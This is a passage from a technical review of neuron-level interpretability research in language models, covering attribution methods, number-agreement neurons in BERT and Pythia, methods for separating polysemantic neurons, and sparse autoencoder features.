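*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) introduced conductance, an early version of integrated gradients for neurons that already measured how much credit flows from each input through a given neuron to the output. We can put the results in a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Each column adds up to that neuron's total conductance. In networks whose layers form a simple chain, each row adds up to the input's ordinary integrated-gradients score, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains. If the plural and list signals were inputs, the invented neuron's column would contain 0.69 and 0.51, which add up to its single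 score of 1.2.

Arora and colleagues do something similar between neurons. They score the link from an earlier neuron $s$ to a later neuron $t$ as

$$e_{s \to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

which estimates how much of $t$'s activation came from $s$. Multiplying $e_{s \to t}/a_t$ by the later neuron's own score converts this into an effect on the prediction. Suppose one earlier neuron supplies the plural signal and another supplies the list signal. Their links to the invented neuron score 2.0 and 1.5, and their effects on the logit are 0.8 and 0.6. The remaining −0.2 belongs to the threshold, which has no earlier neuron behind it.

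This can distinguish two texts in which a neuron has the same activation for different reasons, but it still uses a rule for dividing credit. In a gated neuron, which multiplies two terms, the plural signal might set one term and the list signal the other. Removing either signal would then reduce the activation to zero, and the half rule would give each signal half the credit. This equal split is reasonable, but it is a convention, like the Shapley value.

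Earlier neurons can also have several meanings, so a link from one of them may not show which signal it carries. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this with *ADAG*, a system that describes circuits automatically. It traces each activation all the way back to the input tokens. The resulting attribution profile also records how much the neuron affects each candidate next token. The invented neuron would seem to be responding to the word "waiters" if the credit fell there, and to the list if it fell on the commas and "and".

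A token has many properties, though. "Waiters" is plural, a noun and the name of a job, and credit assigned to the token doesn't distinguish among these properties. To separate them, a researcher would have to compare "waiters" with similar words, such as "waiter" or "chairs".

The profiles also become harder to interpret in deeper layers. *ADAG* sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and examined the texts that activated them most strongly. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, most of the credit went to the beginning-of-text token, which carries no information about the words that follow it. The paper suggests that this may be a side effect of how attention works, and it leaves that token out of the profiles. The profiles of neurons in later layers therefore cover less than half of the credit.

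*ADAG* also misses part of how attention affects a neuron. An attention head's output depends on the information it moves and on the attention weights, which determine which tokens that information comes from. *ADAG* uses RelP, which holds these weights fixed and so traces only the information. Suppose a head attends to "and" only when the current word is a plural noun, such as "waiters", and the information it moves from "and" activates the neuron. The profile would credit "and" for that information but give "waiters" no credit for making the head attend to "and".

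## Do number and agreement neurons decide the model's grammar?

Number agreement is a convenient test of whether a neuron with a high attribution score controls a prediction, because the model chooses between only two forms, such as "this" and "these" or "is" and "are", and only one is grammatical. A neuron can respond reliably to plurals and have a high attribution score even though the model would make the same choice without it.

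### BERT's two number neurons

Niu and colleagues used integrated gradients to score BERT's neurons and tested how the model chooses a determiner (a word such as "this" or "those") to fit a noun. The sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other contains a single error, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". With the determiner hidden, BERT should give "those" a higher probability than "that".

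The 1,000 pairs contained 283 distinct combinations of determiner and noun. The researchers put each combination into all 1,000 sentences to vary the context while keeping the two words the same. They then kept the neurons that reached at least 20% of the highest attribution score in at least 70% of the sentences. If this didn't leave between two and five neurons, they moved the 70% threshold up or down until it did. Every combination therefore gets a short list of neurons, but the lists can differ between nouns.

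The lists were very consistent. Neuron 1094 in layer 9 (counting from zero) appeared for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Neuron 2096 in layer 10 appeared only for the singular determiners, though less reliably. The paper gives two figures for each determiner: 93% or 88% of combinations with "this", and 75% or 81% of those with "that".

Some other neurons on the lists were tied to particular words. Neuron 2686 in layer 11 appeared for 85% of combinations with "that" but for none with "this". Neuron 1835 in the same layer appeared for about 90% of the singular combinations, but the researchers excluded it because it also scored very highly for a few combinations with "these".

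To check the labels, Niu and colleagues set each number neuron to zero and measured the probabilities of 24 words that can come before a noun. Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of every plural word, including "two" and "several", which had not been used in the search. It raised the probabilities of most singular words and had little effect on most words that fit either number. Zeroing the singular neuron had weaker effects, mostly in the opposite direction.

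But BERT rarely changed its answer. It chose the right determiner 100% of the time before the edit and 94.8% after. This drop of 5.2 percentage points was the largest in four tests, and the other drops were between 2.0 and 2.7 points. A model with no information about number would be right about half the time.

When a model strongly prefers one word, as in the earlier example of "are" after "The dogs", editing a neuron can shift the odds without changing the answer. Niu and colleagues conclude that the rest of the model determines the final choice. That seems right, but it doesn't mean the neuron carries little information about number, because other neurons may carry the same information.

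"Number neuron" is also too broad a label. The same two neurons came up in a test with irregular nouns, so they don't depend on regular plural endings. But when BERT had to choose a noun to fit a determiner ("that grocery store" or "that grocery stores"), the search returned more than 20 neurons for singular and more than 20 for plural, including neither of the original two. A test of pronouns such as "themselves" and "herself" produced different neurons again. The neuron for singular pronouns also came up for feminine pronouns, so it may just promote "herself". The evidence supports calling the original two neurons number neurons for determiners.

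### Why "scattered" becomes less likely

Zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which doesn't require a plural noun ("scattered rioting" is grammatical). Niu and colleagues point out that "scattered" is more common with plural nouns, and they found smaller changes for other words that are more common with either singular or plural nouns, such as "any" and "all". They conclude that the neuron reflects how often words occur together and that this doesn't amount to knowledge of grammar.

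The neuron may also represent plurality, which BERT uses to predict any word that plurality makes more likely. Suppose "scattered" accounts for 9 in every 10,000 words before plural nouns and 1 in every 10,000 before singular ones. A model with the information that the noun is plural should give "scattered" a probability of 0.0009. If it loses that information and treats singular and plural as equally likely, the probability should fall to 0.0005. So even if the neuron carried a purely grammatical plural signal, removing it would cut the probability of "scattered" by 44%.

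The drop is therefore weak evidence for the co-occurrence reading. It shows how BERT uses the neuron's output, but a model trained to predict words should use number this way whether or not it has learned a rule. "Scattered" also suggests several things spread over an area, so a neuron that represents the meaning "more than one" would have the same effect.

Nouns whose grammatical number differs from the number of things they refer to would be a better test. "Scissors" takes "these" even when there is only one pair, while "furniture" takes "this" even when there are several pieces. A neuron for grammatical number should be active with "scissors", and one for plurality of meaning should be active with "furniture". To test whether the neuron only reflects which nouns and determiners occur together, researchers could invent a noun, establish its number in the text, and check whether the neuron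 still responds, since BERT has never seen that noun with a determiner. Without such tests, plurality seems the simpler explanation, because one neuron affected "both", "several" and "various" in the same direction even though the search that found it used only "these" and "those".

### Shared units for different kinds of agreement

The BERT searches found different neurons for determiners and pronouns. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, however, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) report considerable overlap between the units used for different kinds of agreement in seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Their "units" are hidden-state coordinates, not MLP neurons. GPT-2 XL, for example, has 48 layers with 1,600 coordinates each, or 76,800 units.

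The study covers all 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each. For every phenomenon, the researchers recorded each unit's absolute activation on the last token of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They used a t-test to rank the units by how much larger these values were in the grammatical sentences, and kept the top 1%, which is 768 units per phenomenon in GPT-2 XL.

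The overlap between two phenomena is the percentage of these selected units that they share. Two random selections would share about 1%. When the researchers split the sentences for a single phenomenon in half and searched each half separately, the overlap was between 63% and 95%, so the method is fairly reliable. When they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", the overlap was 1.03%.

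BLiMP groups the phenomena into 12 categories, three of which concern agreement. One of these is anaphor agreement, in which a word such as "herself" has to match the noun it refers to. The table gives the average overlap between the phenomena in each agreement category and three kinds of comparison:

| Category | Same category | Other kinds of agreement | Other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
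| Subject and verb | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Anaphor | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

Different kinds of agreement share two to three times as many units with each other as with other grammatical phenomena. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, which is evidence against a single set of general grammar units. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma 3 4B, was in the top 1% for 52.

The researchers then checked whether the models used the selected units. Zeroing the top 1% of units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for the same number of randomly chosen units. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.91 in Gemma.

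The difference between ablating the top units and ablating random ones is smaller in other versions of the experiment. In the 2025 preprint of the study, Kryvosheieva and colleagues also zeroed the top 5%, which lowered accuracy by 15.17 points, compared with 12.72 for random units. Replacing the top 1% with their average values instead of zero lowered it by 7.88 points, compared with 5.82. So ablating almost any units would have caused much of the damage in these versions. The researchers also ablated each phenomenon's whole set, including the units it shared with no other kind of agreement. These experiments therefore can't show whether the shared units themselves are important for agreement, and the researchers say that testing this will need further work.

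Number alone is unlikely to explain the overlap if the sentences are balanced, though shared words might. A unit that responds only to plurals would have about the same average on "this cat" and "these cats" as on "this cats" and "these cat", because each pair contains one plural noun. The search favours units that are sensitive to whether two words match, so it would not select this one.

The form of the last word can't explain everything either. Two determiner tests shared 86% of their units, the highest overlap of any pair, even though only one of them varies the last word. In that test, the two sentences end in different nouns ("that grocery store" and "that grocery stores"). In the other, the noun stays the same and the determiner changes ("those horses" and "that horses").

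The units may instead respond to unexpected words of any kind, which is harder to rule out. "That horses" is both ungrammatical and rare. To test this, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning without breaking any rule. The units that distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. The researchers emphasise that this is lower than the overlap between different kinds of agreement, but it is barely lower than the 15.3% for anaphors and well above the overlap between agreement and other grammar. A good part of the overlap could therefore come from a general sensitivity to how well a word fits.

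Comparisons between languages are better evidence that the units track something abstract. In Gemma, the units for Russian agreement overlapped by about 10% with those for English agreement and by about 5% with those for other English grammar. English and Russian use different alphabets, so shared words can't explain the difference. The evidence from Chinese is weaker, because the units for number agreement in Chinese pronouns overlapped with those for English agreement by only 1.0%, the overlap expected by chance.

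The researchers also compared subject-verb agreement across 57 languages and found that languages with similar grammar tended to share more units (a rank correlation of 0.46). But languages with similar grammar are often related and have many similar words, as with Czech and Serbo-Croatian, two Slavic languages that had the highest overlap of any pair (72%).

The study gives reasonable evidence that different kinds of agreement share some machinery. It doesn't show that this machinery consists of dedicated agreement neurons, because many neurons can write to one coordinate and one neuron can write to many. When the researchers searched the outputs of attention and MLP layers separately, they found most of the agreement units in the MLP outputs. MLP neurons are therefore a sensible place to look, but this result doesn't identify which ones matter.

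### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) identified individual MLP neurons for subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B. They gave the model pairs of sentence openings that differed only in the number of the subject, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", and compared the probabilities of singular and plural verbs.

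They measured the agreement gap $G$, the average logarithm of the right verb's probability divided by the wrong verb's. Two interventions then test a set of components. Replacing their activations with averages over many sentences removes the information about number. If the gap falls to $G_{\text{avg}}$, the set's necessity is

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G}$$

Replacing the activations with their values from the partner sentence gives the model the opposite number. If the gap becomes $G_{\text{swap}}$, and changing the subject itself would make it $G_{\text{partner}}$, the set's sufficiency is

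$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{partner}}}$$

Throughout, the "right" verb is the one that fits the original subject, so $G_{\text{partner}}$ is negative.

Yao and colleagues applied these measures to copies of Pythia 1B saved at different points in training. The model learned agreement within the first 2,000 of 143,000 steps. At that point, it took about 555 neurons at the subject's position to reach 50% on both measures. By step 18,000, it took only 21. The circuit later grew to 41 neurons and ended at 31.

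The researchers repeated the analysis on ten copies of Pythia 410M, each trained from a different random start. In eight of them, the number of neurons needed fell from 345–766 to 6–58. The other two had sudden setbacks during training, and one still needed 255 at the end.

The attention heads that carried number information from the subject to the verb also changed during training. Early on, two heads in Pythia 1B's last layer carried most of this information. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and many of the neurons that had worked with one of the earlier heads now worked with this one. The model's accuracy changed little during this shift, so a neuron's role in a circuit can change even when the model's behaviour stays much the same.

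The 18-neuron circuit describes the fully trained model. Yao and colleagues built it partly by hand, starting with neurons that had high RelP scores and adding a few identified using another method. They then removed three of the 21 candidates because doing so made little difference. Ten of the remaining neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12. The head in layer 13 carries the information to the end of the text, where the other eight neurons, in layers 14 and 15, affect the choice of verb.

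The interventions on this circuit had large effects:

| Intervention | Agreement gap | Typical odds, right verb to wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3.48 | 32 to 1 |
| Circuit set to its averages | +0.76 | 2 to 1 |
| Circuit given its values from the partner sentence | −2.29 | 1 to 10 |
| Subject changed to the other number | −3.48 | 1 to 32 |

The circuit's necessity is 78% and its sufficiency is 83%. Using every neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, raises necessity only to 83% and sufficiency only to 88%.

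Swapping this circuit's activations is usually enough to reverse the model's preference, unlike the edits to BERT. But the 18 neurons don't do this on their own. The attention head alone has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%. When the researchers swap the whole circuit, they set the head's output directly, which overrides whatever the ten subject neurons would have sent through it. The 83% is therefore weak evidence of how much those ten neurons contribute. The earlier count is better evidence of what neurons do by themselves. In the trained model, about 31 neurons at the subject account for half of the effect on both measures.

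The circuit is also incomplete. It leaves out the first MLP layer because ablating that layer damages the model's predictions too broadly. Yao and colleagues think this layer may build the number signal that the circuit then carries to the verb. A second attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal.

### Plural detectors with opposite effects

In a controlled test, the ten neurons at the subject fit the label "plural noun" well. Yao and colleagues measured their activations on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 other words, each after "The". The neurons' average activations ranged from 1.0 to 3.6 on plurals and were close to zero on singular nouns and other words. But most of the plurals ended in "-s", and the test did not include pronouns or lists, so these neurons could still have a broader meaning in ordinary text, such as "more than one".

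The eight neurons near the verb show that what a neuron detects doesn't determine its effect. Neuron 1160 in layer 14 is active when the subject is plural, and raises the probability of "are", "were" and "have". Neuron 2511 in layer 15 is also active for plural subjects, but it makes the plural verb less likely. A probe could label both "plural subject". Five of the eight neurons make the correct verb less likely, and setting all five to their averages makes the agreement gap 25% larger. It isn't clear why training leaves them in place. They may keep the model from becoming overconfident, or help with predictions that the study didn't test.

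Most of the evidence suggests that the circuit handles agreement in general and doesn't just store particular word pairs. All 16 subjects used to find it were words for people, such as "guard" and "doctor". Its sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subjects and 85% with 36 new pairs of verb forms. It was also 82% on 80 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia, where the subjects included "walls", "symptoms" and "objectives".

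It did much worse when an adverb came before the verb. For beginnings such as "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42%, and the model still favoured the original verb after the swap. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons near the verb may work only when the preceding word belongs to a noun phrase. If so, the model needs other neurons to use the same number information after "often", and "verb agreement" is too broad a label for these eight neurons.

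### Marked plurals and default singulars

The ten subject neurons all respond to plurals, and none responds specifically to singulars. This fits Solinsky and Pakhomov's proposal that Pythia 70M marks plural nouns and treats singular as the default, although their evidence comes from sparse autoencoder features, not neurons.

Solinsky and Pakhomov also tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", and measured each model's preference for singular or plural forms across 367 verbs. They copied a feature's value on the noun from one sentence into the other. A strength of 1 means that this change moved the verb preference all the way to that of the sentence the value came from, and 0 means that it had no effect.

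The table gives the range of results for each model's strongest plural feature on three kinds of sentence. All three features come from the models' embeddings, before any layer has processed the tokens:

| Model | Making a plural subject act as singular | Making a singular subject act as plural |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.47 to 1.10 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
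| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.96 |

In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural mark works better than adding it, as we would expect if a singular noun needs no mark of its own. In Llama, adding it works better. Still, across the three models, the researchers found only one embedding feature that was higher on singular nouns and had a substantial effect on the verb.

Part of this asymmetry could come from the method, because sparse autoencoders are trained to use few features at a time. If plural nouns are rarer than singular ones, an autoencoder can use fewer features by marking only plurals, even if the model itself treats the two alike. But Yao and colleagues measured the subject neurons in Pythia 1B without an autoencoder, and those neurons are also near zero on singular nouns.

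The default seems to apply mainly to nouns. Closer to the output, Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia 70M that promotes singular verbs, and the most important effect of a plural subject was to suppress this feature. The circuit in Pythia 1B also includes neurons near the verb that are active only with singular subjects. So a noun without a plural mark can produce an active signal for a singular verb later in the model.

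Pythia 70M has several plural features, which respond to a word's meaning as well as its number. One is strongest on people and organisations, such as "teachers" and "companies", and another on objects, such as "lamps" and "cameras". A third is strongest on words connected with art, religion and communication, including "poems", "churches" and "emails", and all three affect the verb.

The strengths of individual features aren't shares of the whole effect. In one set of sentences with relative clauses, eight plural features in Pythia had individual strengths between 0.20 and 0.64 for turning a plural subject into a singular one, and these add up to 3.6, far more than the whole effect. One likely reason is that the features point in overlapping directions, so removing one also removes part of the others. Solinsky and Pakhomov acknowledge this overlap and suspect that their method split some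 single features into several.

The same plural signal can also help in one sentence and favour the wrong verb in another. Pythia 70M uses a particular feature to produce plural verbs only when other words separate the subject from the verb. The model copies this feature onto the words after a plural subject, which helps after "The boys that the mother sees", where the next verb belongs to "boys". But after "The boys that the mother", the next verb belongs to "mother" and should be singular. The feature is still active there and favours a plural verb, and removing it strengthens the model's preference for the correct form.

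Another feature strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers added it at the end of sentences like "The boys that the mother sees". But when they measured the feature without changing anything, its value followed the number of "mother", the noun inside the clause. The first experiment alone would have wrongly suggested that the model uses the feature to make the verb agree with the main subject, "boys". The model could respond to the feature in these sentences, but it wasn't using it for that agreement.

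## Can the meanings inside one neuron be separated?

An attribution score gives a neuron one number, even when several signals produced its activation. Researchers have tried to recover a neuron's separate meanings from how strongly it fires, from clusters of the texts that activate it, and from learned features that replace neurons. Others argue that some of these apparently separate meanings are one word used in different senses.

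### Does the strength of firing give the meaning away?

Neuron A, the invented neuron from the first section, has an activation of 1 on plural nouns and 0.7 on closing brackets. A researcher who knew this could guess from the activation alone which of the two was present.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, turn this idea into a method called NeuronLens. Their "neurons" are hidden-state coordinates, mostly from a layer near the output. For each concept $c$, they collect a coordinate's values on texts with that label and calculate the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$. The concept's range is

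$$[\mu_c - \tau\sigma_c,\;\; \mu_c + \tau\sigma_c]$$

with $\tau = 2.5$, which covers almost 99% of a normal distribution. To remove a concept, they set a coordinate to zero only when its value falls inside that concept's range. They compare this with setting the same coordinate to zero on every text.

The largest improvement came from a task with 14 topics taken from Wikipedia. In Llama 3.2 3B, zeroing 30% of the coordinates outright lowered accuracy on the topics meant to be kept by 91 percentage points. Zeroing them only within the range lowered it by 66, which is 25 points less. In GPT-2, the same change reduced the drop from 15 points to under 2, an improvement of about 14. (The paper's introduction attributes the 14-point figure to Llama, but its results table attributes it to GPT-2.) GPT-2 had the better result despite the smaller improvement, because it lost the target topic and kept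 the others, while Llama still lost most of its accuracy on the other topics.

The range method barely reduced side effects when there were only two concepts. On two collections of film reviews labelled positive or negative, it reduced the damage to the other label in Llama by 0.8 to 2 points. For one of four news categories in GPT-2, it increased the damage. The probability of the right answer in the other categories fell by an average of 51 points, compared with 4 when the coordinates were set to zero throughout.

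This can happen because the ranges are wide. Suppose a coordinate's values for two concepts follow normal distributions of equal width. If the means are one standard deviation apart, the range for one concept includes 93% of the other's values. At three standard deviations it includes 31%, and the share drops below 1% only at about five. Many concepts in Llama are much less than five standard deviations apart. On texts labelled by emotion, two concepts overlapped by more than 75% in 42% of comparisons, and by less than 25% in 4%.

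The method did better on verb forms, which matter more here. Haider and colleagues tried to stop Llama from predicting one form while leaving the others intact. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Form removed | Zero everywhere: this form | Zero everywhere: other forms | Zero in range: this form | Zero in range: other forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do | −46 | −25 | −55 | −8 |
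| does | −95 | −17 | −92 | +15 |
| has | −33 | −36 | −45 | −4 |
| have | −90 | −29 | −86 | −11 |

Zeroing whole coordinates to remove "has" did slightly more damage to the other forms than to "has" itself. When the intervention was limited to ranges of activation values, the damage fell almost entirely on "has". This is fairly good evidence that the size of an activation carries usable information. But each concept here is a particular word, and coordinates near the output may just reflect the word the model is about to produce, so the result doesn't show that a coordinate has one range for singular and another for plural. Some of the benefit may also come from changing fewer activations, which a control using random ranges of the same width could test.

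### Overlap that comes from the ranking

Haider and colleagues also report that the most important coordinates for different concepts overlap heavily, which they take as a sign of widespread polysemanticity. In GPT-2, the top 30% of coordinates for positive reviews and the top 30% for negative reviews had more than 60% in common. Two random lists of that length would share about 30%.

The ranking could produce much of this overlap by itself, because it orders coordinates by their average absolute activation on a concept's texts without comparing that to their activation on other texts. A coordinate that stayed near 100 on every review would rank near the top of both lists but carry no information about sentiment. One that was 0.5 on every positive review and −0.5 on every negative review would separate the two perfectly but rank equally low on both lists.

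*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) plots a coordinate of the first kind in Gemma 2 2B. Its values run from roughly 120 to 240 across all four categories of news. A fairer list would rank coordinates by how much their average on one concept differs from their average on the others. Haider and colleagues used a ranking based on such differences for the verb forms, so this objection doesn't affect that experiment.

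### One activation, two concepts

For a single prediction, a researcher needs to know how likely each concept is given the activation at hand. Fereidouni and colleagues calculate this as

$$\pi_c(a) = \frac{p(a \mid c)}{\sum_m p(a \mid m)}$$

where $p(a \mid c)$ is how often the value $a$ occurs on texts with concept $c$. Their editing method then multiplies the activation by $1 - \pi_c(a)$, so it suppresses a typical value strongly and an ambiguous one only partly.

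The formula treats all concepts as equally common. Suppose an activation is three times as likely on a plural noun as on a closing bracket. The formula gives a 75% chance that the token is a plural noun. In computer code with nine closing brackets for every plural noun, the correct figure is 25%.

Separating the meanings is harder when one token has both properties. The invented neuron in the "waiters" example has an activation of 1.5 on a plural noun outside a list, 1.0 on a singular noun in a list, and 3.0 on a plural noun in a list. Ranges learned from the first two cases could exclude 3.0, even though both properties contributed to it. This problem doesn't arise with news articles that have one label each, but grammatical properties constantly occur together.

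A clean separation by strength also doesn't mean that the model uses strength to tell the concepts apart. In the invented network, the later layer distinguishes plural nouns from brackets by comparing neuron A with neuron B, which doesn't require the gap between 1 and 0.7 that helps the researcher.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

PRISM, the method from *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* that gives a neuron several descriptions, doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. It works in three steps:

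1. Run a large collection of web text through the model, and sample 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by the neuron's average activation.
2. Convert each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and sort the vectors into five clusters.
3. Give a language model the 20 most strongly activating excerpts from each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and have it write a short description of what they share.

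The researchers score a description by having a language model write ten texts that fit it and comparing the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 control texts. The score is the probability that a random text from the ten activates the neuron more than a random control text does, so 0.5 is chance level.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports that on MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that produces only one. The average over all five was 0.65. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best scored 0.71 on average, and the average over all five was 0.52.

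Picking the best of five raises the score even if none of the descriptions is any good. With only ten texts per description, luck matters enough that useless descriptions would reach about 0.61 this way.

The June 2025 version of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports a direct check in which descriptions taken at random from other neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.65 when the researchers kept the best of five. The improvement for GPT-2 XL is therefore real, but 0.65 is a better baseline for it than 0.5. If the same holds in Llama, a score of 0.71 is only a small improvement.

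The clustering step may also work poorly for grammar. It groups excerpts by their overall meaning, so the excerpts for a plural-noun neuron could fall into clusters about cooking, football and law. The language model might still use the marked tokens to label these clusters "plural nouns", but it could just as easily describe the clusters' topics. The clusters also depend on the text collection, as in the BERT illusion. A meaning that produces only moderate activations, like the brackets for neuron A, may never reach the top 1%.

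NeuronScope, the method from Liu and colleagues, clusters statements about the neuron instead of the excerpts. A language model writes broad explanations of the strongest activations, then splits them into single conditions, such as firing on the symbol "#". The system groups similar conditions without a preset number of groups, picks one condition from each group, and rewrites it for up to five rounds to improve its score. The score is the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those that another model predicts from the description.

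The final correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across three models. Rewriting the descriptions raised the correlations by 0.05 to 0.10, but the main comparison is with NeuronScope's own descriptions before rewriting, so it is little evidence of whether several descriptions work better than one.

NeuronScope's published examples show that its procedure can divide one meaning into several and lose another, so the number of meanings it finds can be unreliable. For one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, it lists the town name "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and towns anywhere in the world, which are all one idea at different levels of detail. For another neuron, the early explanations include words about calculation, such as "Compute", but the final six descriptions all concern programming symbols and code, and three of them involve comments or the symbol "#".

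### Do good descriptions predict effects?

These scores measure how well a description predicts when a neuron fires, which may reveal little about how the neuron affects the output. Neuron 2511 in Pythia 1B is active for plural subjects but makes plural verbs less likely. "Plural subjects" would score well as a description of its inputs but wrongly suggest that it makes plural verbs more likely.

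Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested descriptions of units by changing a unit's strength and observing the model's output. Descriptions based on the texts that activate a unit failed to capture the effects. Descriptions based on the unit's influence on the output did better, and combining both kinds of evidence worked best overall.

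*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a study of vision models, points out that ablation experiments usually identify which neurons a model relies on without checking whether the descriptions of those neurons are right. To check a description, a researcher has to derive a specific prediction from it, for example that removing the neuron's activation will shift the model towards "is" over "are" after a plural subject but won't affect its predictions in a list of singular nouns.

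### Two meanings or one word?

A neuron that fires on "bank" in both "the bank approved the loan" and "the bank of the river" may just be responding to the word "bank", even though it looks polysemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that measures of superposition often wrongly count this kind of response to a shared word as polysemanticity.

They recorded MLP activations on 407 words with more than one sense, in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. For each word, they compared pairs of sentences that shared the word, the sense, both or neither. If $S$ is the average similarity between the activations in a pair, their measure is

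$$R = \frac{S_{\text{same word, different sense}} - S_{\text{different word, same sense}}}{S_{\text{same word, same sense}} - S_{\text{different word, different sense}}}$$

A positive $R$ means that sharing a word makes activations more alike than sharing a sense does. $R$ was positive in every model. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

This result is partly due to how transformers work, since both uses of "bank" start with the same token embedding. The embeddings alone give an $R$ of 0.71 in GPT-2. The later fall in $R$ is consistent with the model gradually using context to separate the senses. Still, two unrelated dictionary senses aren't enough to show that a neuron stores two unrelated features.

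How much shared words exaggerate polysemanticity depends on the test. When Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard measures to their own data, about 57% of the input pairs that made neurons look polysemantic shared a word, but all of their target words were ambiguous. Correcting for word identity reclassified only 6.5% of the supposedly polysemantic neurons in one layer of GPT-2, and 10.4% on average across layers.

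They then looked for neurons that respond differently to a word's two senses. Fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons in any layer did so strongly. For 53 words, the researchers replaced the activations of 142 neurons at a time with their averages and measured the change in perplexity on sentences with each sense:

| Neurons ablated | Sentences with sense A | Sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
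| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Similar response to both senses | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result is clear for sense B but much weaker for sense A, because ablating random neurons changed perplexity on the same sentences slightly more, and in the opposite direction. The paper describes the selective neurons overall as 6.6 times as specific as those that respond to both senses, but this figure averages a ratio of about 3 for sense A and more than 10 for sense B.

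This approach sorts neurons into groups but doesn't divide any single neuron's activation. It does suggest a way to check grammatical labels. If a supposed verb neuron fires on "run" in both "they run" and "a long run", it may be responding to the word itself, so a researcher should compare the two uses before concluding that the neuron has separate verb and noun meanings.

### Replacing neurons with learned features

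A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$ and approximates it as a sum of learned directions $d_i$, each multiplied by a strength $f_i$:

$$x = \sum_i f_i\,d_i + \varepsilon$$

(This leaves out a constant term.) There are usually many more directions than coordinates in $x$, but only a few have nonzero strengths on any one token. The reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ is the part of $x$ that the features don't capture. If neurons look mixed because of superposition, these directions might correspond to the features that the neurons share.

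Fereidouni and colleagues tested whether autoencoder features separate concepts better than hidden-state coordinates do. Their score compares a unit's activation distributions for different concepts, and ranges from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. For four parts of speech in Gemma 2 2B, the average score was 0.34 for the original coordinates, 0.54 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, and 0.60 for one with about 65,000. The share of the 80 most active units common to all four parts of speech was about 38% for the original coordinates and about 18% for the smaller autoencoder.

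The improvement is hard to interpret because a unit automatically scores 1 if it fires for only one concept. A rare feature that happened to fire on a few nouns would get a perfect score. If 39% of the larger autoencoder's features scored 1 this way and the rest were no better than the original coordinates, the average would still be 0.60.

The editing experiments are a more practical test. The table gives the drop in accuracy on the part of speech that the researchers tried to remove, minus the average drop on the others, in percentage points:

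| Edit | Original coordinates | Features from four autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Set chosen units to zero | 11.5 | 0 |
| Set them to zero only within the concept's range | 15.1 | 4.6 to 6.1 |
| Reduce them according to $\pi_c(a)$ | 22.4 | 21.6 to 38.2 |

Only the last method worked better on most of the autoencoders than on the original model. Range masking, the method from NeuronLens, did much worse. So features with higher separation scores don't always allow cleaner edits, although higher scores tended to go with cleaner edits across all the data sets.

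### What the features miss

Autoencoders have faults of their own, and several of them come from the training objective:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{sparsity}(f)$$

The first term penalises the difference between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the second penalises using many features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that only the first term is directly tied to the model's behaviour.

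One fault of autoencoders is splitting, in which they may learn separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even if the model uses the general category. Adding more features tends to make splitting worse.

Another is absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on cases that a more specific feature covers. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that fires on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because "Lily" has its own feature.

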